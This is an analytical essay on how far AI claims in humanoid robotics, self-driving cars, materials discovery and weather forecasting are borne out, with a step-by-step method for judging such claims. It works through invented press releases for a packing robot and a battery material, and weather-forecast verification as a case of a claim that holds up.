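According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in January that no company building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that methods that succeed with language don't work for robotics. One reason to think so is that a robot chooses from a continuous range of movements and a tiny error can ruin the task, whereas a language model picks each word from a fixed list and a slightly odd choice rarely ruins a paragraph.

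LeCun co-founded a company that is developing a different approach, so he has a commercial interest too. He also spoke before Figure, Generalist and Skild AI announced their August and September gains. Those gains make "no idea" look too strong, although none of the three companies has shown a general-purpose robot that people can rely on.

Robots are learning tasks from less data. Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of recordings to teach its robot the sock task, while Skild AI says its newest model can learn a task from one video. But Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics considers it a fundamental mistake to think that more data is the answer. Video, for example, doesn't record what a hand feels. A robot can partly make up for this by watching whether a piece of fruit squashes, but the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming* calls this an imperfect substitute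 for touch.

More data also makes it harder to tell whether a robot can do something new. A robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently by combining skills the model had learned separately. But Newsroom America reports that the company then found a little related material in the model's training data, which could explain what the robot did. The correct explanation matters for any chore that nobody has recorded.

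First successes at hard tasks have come quickly. Physical Intelligence's robot did most of the tasks on Holson's first list within months, but it failed on nearly half of its attempts. It is much less clear how long dependable success will take.

Some physical limits also remain even with better software. A humanoid's battery involves trade-offs between weight, strength, running time and cost, and the Financial Times argues that even a revolution in AI would not remove them. Hardware does improve, as Unitree's progress with overheating shows, but engineers have to build and test each new version.

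Some founders are cautious. Pete Florence of Generalist, for example, acknowledges that some kinds of transfer are still difficult. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was much bolder and claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability during 2026. In August, BMW's humanoids were still slower than people at a single logistics job.

### The case that the last stretch is slow

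Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* gives a rule of thumb based on his almost five decades in the field. Under this rule, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine takes another ten years, so 99.99% takes at least 20 years. A home robot that did 20 chores a day would fail about once every 50 days at 99.9%, and once every 500 days at 99.99%.

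The sceptical case also has three premises:

1. Customers need a robot that works almost every time without its makers' help.
2. Many of the remaining failures come from rare events, which developers discover only through long use.
3. Even a reliable machine takes years to manufacture, install and support in large numbers.

Brooks points out that graduate students can keep a robot working through a laboratory demonstration, while a customer at home has no such help. This difference is real, but the reliability customers need varies greatly. DYNA already has paying clients for towels that pass inspection 99% of the time, and Epoch AI thinks a home robot could sell well at just over 90% reliability. A robot that carries hot soup near a toddler would need to be far more reliable.

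Rare events cause so much trouble because there are many kinds of them. Suppose a robot can't handle 1,000 different situations, each of which comes up once in 10,000 working hours. It will meet one of them every ten hours on average. If engineers fix the robot's handling of 100 of these situations, it will still fail about every 11 hours.

Optimists make a good point that a thousand robots can together gain 10,000 hours of experience in ten hours, and that a software fix for one can go to all of them. A broadly trained model may also cope with a situation no engineer anticipated. But to collect this experience, a company has to put many robots into varied homes, and customers may not want them until they are reliable.

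Installing robots is slow and expensive partly because each site is different. Understanding AI reports that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. More general models should reduce the set-up work, though faults may be harder to trace in a neural network than in ordinary code.

Physical technology can also spread faster than experts expect. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when Brooks published his first dated forecasts in January 2018. Eight years later the total was 582, growth of 38% a year, which he says he did not foresee. But the rocket already worked well in 2018, so its growth is not evidence of how fast a promising machine becomes reliable.

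Brooks's rule is based on experience rather than a systematic count of technologies, and the delay it measures depends on which demonstration is counted as the first. In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each. DYNA's commercial towel folding came about 15 years later, as Brooks would predict. But the Berkeley robot used hand-written rules, and learned policies like DYNA's went from promising demonstrations to paid work in only a few years. If broad training is a new technology that speeds up every task, the history of older methods may be a poor guide to future delays.

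### What happened to self-driving cars

Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who think learned robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was committed to making sure he would never need one. In 2016, Ford promised a mass-produced car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

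Urmson's son would now be about 22, and fully self-driving cars are still not for sale. But Google's project became Waymo, which operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

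By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction means about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison is limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and because deaths are too rare to compare separately. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three would be typical over this distance.

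Brooks describes three groups of people who still help the cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California between July and September, or about one every 206 miles. Even if every stop had happened during a different ride, 96% of rides would have had none. But the rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter, so the need for remote staff grew with the miles driven.

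Waymo has not yet shown that its service is profitable, either. Nearly 48% of its miles in California that quarter had no passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. Waymo also stopped using freeways in May for more than two months, after what Brooks describes as a number of safety incidents.

Sceptics and optimists can both cite this record. Sceptics can point out that Brooks rode in one of the project's cars on a California highway in 2012, and that 14 years later the service still covers only parts of some cities. Optimists can reply that Urmson was right about the technology, though not the date, because the cars now drive themselves, and more safely than people do, and Waymo went from five major cities in 2025 to 15 by October 2026.

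Whether a claim was early or false also depends on who made it. The industry's general promise has partly come true, but Ford's and Lyft's promises about their own cars and rides did not. Waymo's success does not help people who invested in 2016 in a company that failed to deliver.

Even Brooks's forecasts depend on definitions. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer pick-up and drop-off anywhere in its area before 2032. Waymo says its riders can already go where they want within its service areas, so it has arguably beaten his date by years. But Brooks doesn't count cars with remote helpers as driverless, and one recently failed to drop him off at his house.

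If robot manipulation is where self-driving was in 2015 and develops at the same pace, it will reach Waymo's present position in about 2037. Hurst similarly estimates that it will take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. Robots could arrive sooner than the comparison suggests, because a robot that drops a sock is much less dangerous than a car that runs a red light, so companies can release robots at lower reliability. They could also take longer, because Waymo started with a mature machine and one task, while a home robot needs better hands and has to do hundreds of tasks.

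### What progress in mathematics implies

AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics than in robotics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

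An AI system can try a proof step, learn whether it is valid and try another, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. To test an alloy, researchers first have to make it, which can take a week or more, and the measurements may still be ambiguous. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can solve problems that people have failed to solve for generations, but weak evidence about how soon AI will produce a dependable robot or a better battery.

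Progress on computers can still speed up physical work indirectly. AI can write control software, improve simulators and choose more informative experiments. General-purpose models may also be able to steer robots. In X Square Robot's simulated test, GPT-6 Astra did this about as well as a specialised policy.

How much AI speeds up a project depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose a new version of a robot takes six months to develop and six months to test at customers' sites. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant development could only double the speed. To do better, the company would have to shorten the testing, for example by testing more robots at once or by building a simulator good enough to replace some of the tests.

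### The same arguments about materials

Optimists about materials discovery can argue that GNoME's and MatterGen's announcements were also early. Researchers are training programs to recognise which crystals will be disordered, and automated laboratories can record the kinds of failures that chemists left unpublished. Both should raise the share of predictions that lead to real compounds.

Making and testing samples, which sceptics can argue limits progress, may not remain the main obstacle. The A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would take about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 materials that GNoME predicted to be stable. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three years, and better selection would remove most of the candidates.

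Durability testing is harder to speed up. If a battery takes two hours to charge and two to discharge, 1,000 cycles take about five and a half months. A laboratory can test many batteries at once, but each still has to complete its cycles one after another.

AI can shorten some of these tests. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) used data from a battery's first 100 cycles to predict how many it would last, with an average error of about 9%. But they trained and tested their model on one type of commercial battery, and a new material may wear out in a way that is absent from the training data. The sceptical case is therefore stronger for durability than for choosing which compounds to make.

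### Observations that would favour one side

Waymo's goals for 2027 are useful tests of whether the gap will close. It plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also hopes to start a service that year in Tokyo, where cars drive on the left and many streets are narrower than in the US (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*).

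Brooks's forecast that driverless taxis won't serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 is a weaker test. Waymo has named only 15 more US cities as "up next", so it could carry out its plans in full and Brooks would still be right. His forecast about home robots is more useful. He expects that before 2030 no product, even an expensive one, will be able to get around almost any American home with its steps and clutter.

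The table combines these forecasts with two suggested tests, for household chores and new materials.

| By the end of | Would favour the optimists | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Waymo has about 20,000 vehicles, carries passengers in Tokyo and needs remote help far less often than every 206 miles | Waymo misses its targets, or its cars need help as often as before |
| 2028 | Outside testers find that a robot completes 90% of several hundred ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes without an operator | Home robots still need operators for most unfamiliar chores |
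| 2029 | A company sells a robot that can get around almost any American home | No such robot is on sale |
| 2030 | A commercial product contains a material that AI proposed and nobody had made before | No such material has got beyond laboratory samples |

Waymo's results will be better evidence about how fast a reliable machine can spread than about when robots will handle objects well. Brooks expects the hands of working humanoids to remain far less capable than human hands beyond 2036. A robot that could button shirts and pack groceries in ordinary homes before then would be strong evidence against his prediction, even if Waymo's expansion had stalled.

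## How to assess a claim

The forecasts for 2027 to 2030 can be checked when those years come, but buyers, investors and readers have to judge most claims when they appear. They can assess much of a claim by working through the same steps each time.

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out to be false. Nothing could disprove "Our robot is transforming logistics", but a customer's records could disprove "Our robot packs 98% of boxes without help".
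2. Identify the kind of claim: a demonstration, a measured result, a deployment or a forecast. If it combines two of these, separate them, because evidence for one part may not support the other.
3. Find the number of attempts, the conditions, the human help, the speed and the baseline. For a robot, ask whether the testers moved the camera and the objects or changed only the lighting.
4. Ask whether the test cases were new to the system. If they were also in its training data, a good score may only show that it remembers them.
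5. Find out who ran the test and counted the successes. A maker's own figures may be accurate, but an outsider who was free to publish a bad result is a better source.
6. Look for reported failures. They show what is likely to go wrong in use, and a maker that reports none after hundreds of attempts may be using a narrow definition of failure.
7. Write down what the evidence supports and how confident to be in it.

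Makers often leave some of these questions unanswered, which is a reason to be less confident in the claim but isn't evidence that the system failed. When Xu and colleagues compared 28 scientific workflows, they marked unreported capabilities as "unrecorded" rather than absent.

### A packing robot

Suppose a company issues this press release: "98% success packing boxes, deployed at three sites." It combines a measured result with a deployment, so many readers would assume that the robot achieves 98% at all three sites. When a reporter asks, the company explains that the figure comes from its own laboratory, where the robot succeeded in 49 of 50 trials.

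The 95% confidence interval for 49 successes in 50 trials runs from about 89.4% to 99.95%. For a robot that packs 200 boxes an hour, that could mean anything from one failure in ten hours to about 21 an hour. A worker who has to fix the robot's mistakes could also do another job at the lowest failure rate, but would have to fix a box about every three minutes at the highest.

The reporter then asks about human help. In two of the 49 successes, an employee straightened a box that was about to jam. If customers need the robot to work alone, those two trials count as failures, and the result is 47 out of 50, or 94%, with an interval from about 83% to 99%.

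Those two boxes affect the comparison with a person at the same bench, who packs 240 boxes an hour and gets 99.5% of them right. The person is faster than the robot. The person is also clearly more accurate by the stricter count, but by the company's count, 50 trials are too few to show which is more accurate. The robot had trained on every product in the test, so the trials provide no evidence about how it would handle a new one.

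Only one of the three sites is a production deployment, with a customer paying for a robot that works every shift. The second customer is halfway through a two-week pilot, and the third has not yet switched its robot on.

That customer's records would be much better evidence than the laboratory trials. If 32 of the 1,600 boxes the robot packs in an eight-hour shift failed, the success rate would still be 98%, but the interval would shrink to between about 97.2% and 98.6%, or three to six failures an hour. This assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, for example whenever a certain product arrives, the customer would need records from many shifts.

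Without those records, the evidence supports a more modest claim, that the robot packed 47 of 50 familiar boxes alone and two more with help in the maker's laboratory, and that one customer uses it for regular work. A buyer could be confident that the robot can pack boxes, but not that it needs little supervision.

### A battery material

A second invented press release reads, "Our AI has discovered a new material for safer batteries." A testable version would be, "We have made a lithium compound that nobody had reported, and it conducts lithium at least as well as the materials in today's batteries." This version doesn't cover safety, which would need separate tests.

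The reporter first asks how far below the convex hull the compound lies. The company says 15 meV per atom, based on one database. Typical errors are larger, so this figure would be weak evidence of stability if the company had only a prediction. But the company has also made a sample, so the more important question is what the sample contains.

The company's chemists should have compared their X-ray data with both ordered and disordered versions of the compound, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did. If both versions fit the data equally well, they would need another method, such as neutron diffraction.

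The database label "theoretical", which the company cites as evidence, isn't enough to show that its compound is new. The Materials Project gives the same label to YSnCu, one of the Florida team's targets, although the main database of experimental structures includes YSnCu. Someone also has to search the published literature, including for disordered versions and close relatives of the compound.

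A second laboratory should follow the recipe and measure how well its own sample conducts lithium. If the company only repeats its measurement on the same instrument, it may repeat the same mistake.

If the company compared its data only with the ordered structure, searched one database and has not sent samples to anyone, the evidence supports only the claim that it has made something that may contain a new compound. That could be worth following up, but it is a much weaker claim than having made a new battery material.

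### A claim that passes

The claim that AI can forecast the weather better than the leading physics-based systems is well supported. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it, which requires a supercomputer. AI models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast within minutes on a single chip.

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check. Forecasters publish them before the weather happens, so they can't choose the best attempt afterwards, and the weather they predict can't be in the training data. Outsiders can score every forecast against the same observations. Researchers also share sets of past forecasts, such as WeatherBench 2, which *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used to compare three AI models with a leading physics-based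 one.

That physics-based model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which began issuing AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model's errors are 5% to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning. ECMWF was evaluating its own AI model, but it used one of the strongest baselines available.

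An outside body, the US National Hurricane Center, scores Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts along with those of its own forecasters and the other models they consult. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain the method in the Center's *Forecast Verification Report*. After each season, staff measure the distance between each predicted position of a storm and its actual position. They compare models only on identical sets of forecasts, so a model can't improve its score by skipping difficult ones.

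They also calculate skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline. This baseline uses a storm's recent movement and data from past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 100 miles and a forecast misses by 40, the skill is 60%.

In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's model predicted storms' positions slightly better than the Center's own forecasters for 12 to 72 hours ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it beat them for 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available. The Center also reported its own failures, including Atlantic forecasts that missed both official targets for 48 hours ahead. The average position error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and the average wind-speed error was 13.7 knots against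 a goal of 10.

Google's model has done even better in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 6 the model's five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the Center's. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. In August, Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that it was releasing the model openly, so outsiders can run it.

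In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. Conventional models at first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while Google's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) adds that, three days ahead, Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based forecasts put it at least a day too late. These preliminary scores from a single storm are weaker evidence than two seasons of results, but they are consistent with those results.

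### Where AI forecasts are still weak

AI models are generally better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. In 2025, Google's model roughly matched the Center's forecasters on wind speed in the Atlantic, but specialised hurricane models beat it at longer range in the eastern Pacific. ECMWF's AI model was far worse, and Lowry describes its wind-speed forecasts that year as less accurate than a simple estimate from past storms.

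*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's response. According to Lowry, the correction cut the error to a third when ECMWF tested it on storms from 2025. It applies only to the model's single forecast, not yet to its ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes.

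ECMWF's AI model can miss the strongest winds near a storm's centre, partly because it uses a grid of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF publicly lists this among the model's known faults. Most AI weather models still need a conventional system to supply the starting state of the atmosphere, so they have not fully replaced physics-based forecasting.

Researchers disagree about how well AI models forecast extreme weather, partly because they score the forecasts differently. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on. When they scored only the occasions when a record occurred, the physics-based model tended to do best. But that test ignores false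 alarms, so a forecaster who predicted record heat every day could do well on it. On scores that also counted false alarms, the AI models generally did better.

Neither kind of score is neutral between misses and false alarms. The AI models predicted extremes too rarely and lost points mostly for misses, while the physics-based model predicted them more often and lost points mostly for false alarms. One of the scores that favoured AI could penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A city that needs to open cooling centres might prefer a score that penalises misses more heavily.

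Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the fairest way to compare AI and physics-based weather models is to compare ensembles, because both then give probabilities. In their test of heat forecasts over land in 2022, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

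Here too, the size of AI's advantage depends on the baseline. Weather services usually correct a physics-based ensemble statistically before they use it, and the corrected version missed only 9% to 16% of records. In predicting the chance of a record three days ahead, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had 24% less error than the uncorrected ensemble on a standard score, but only about 12% less than the corrected one. The result covers one year and one type of extreme, so it doesn't show that AI is better at forecasting every kind of dangerous weather.

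### Standards and outside tests

Humanoid robots have no equivalent of the Hurricane Center's annual report. *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, from the US standards institute NIST, says the last rigorous comparison between humanoids was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest. NIST designed the tests for that contest in 2013 and 2014. In April 2026, NIST proposed a new set of basic movement and handling tasks that any commercial humanoid should be able to do.

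The proposal would let companies use the same equipment and tasks, which would be a big improvement. NIST plans to give some US manufacturers the equipment for free and publish the designs. Nvidia and Google DeepMind have already copied NIST's standard boards for testing assembly skills, according to Saidi (2026) in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*.

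NIST's planned tests for humanoid robots would be voluntary, and makers could run them on their own robots. Companies with weak robots could opt out, which would make the industry look better than it is. NIST also plans to combine the results to show the state of the art, so a buyer might not learn how a particular robot did. Results from outside test centres that name each robot would be much more useful to buyers.

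Safety standards are further along, but they don't test whether a robot performs as claimed. In June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was reviewing a committee draft of a standard for robots that could fall over if they lost power. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public and excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, so the standard may not be ready until mid-2028.

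ISO is separately updating its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, including those used at home. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update covers hazards and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. Meeting even a strict safety standard would not show that a robot is useful, since a robot could be safe without being able to do its job.

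Blind testing at several sites would address performance more directly. RoboArena's network of seven universities has already shown that this works for research policies. A company could submit its software to a similar network or lend robots to several laboratories. Buyers would benefit mainly because the company could no longer control what the public saw, though that is probably also the main reason a company would refuse.

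The easiest reform in materials research would be to publish failed syntheses. Di Gianluca and colleagues released their data and code for all 34 targets, including the 26 that did not form. They argue that reporting failures would improve the computed hulls and show which criteria predict success. If the large databases linked each predicted compound to past attempts to make it, chemists could also avoid unknowingly repeating one another's failures.

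### Dismissing good results

Readers who have seen many inflated claims can wrongly dismiss a sound result because its publicity was exaggerated. In *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Jonathan Hurst says that many startups "kind of prey on" people's tendency to overestimate humanoids, because it helps them raise money. He may be right, but a startup that does this can still build a good robot. Someone who rejected the A-Lab's whole announcement because it exaggerated how many compounds were new would have missed a real advance in automation.

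Old test results can be as misleading as new promotional claims. A review of the 2025 hurricane season would be right to call ECMWF's AI model terrible at predicting wind speed, but ECMWF corrected this in its single forecast in August 2026. Robots can also improve quickly, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes. Before using a test to judge a system, a reader should check which version the testers used and when. If the maker has since released a new version, the old score may be too low, but the new version still needs its own test.
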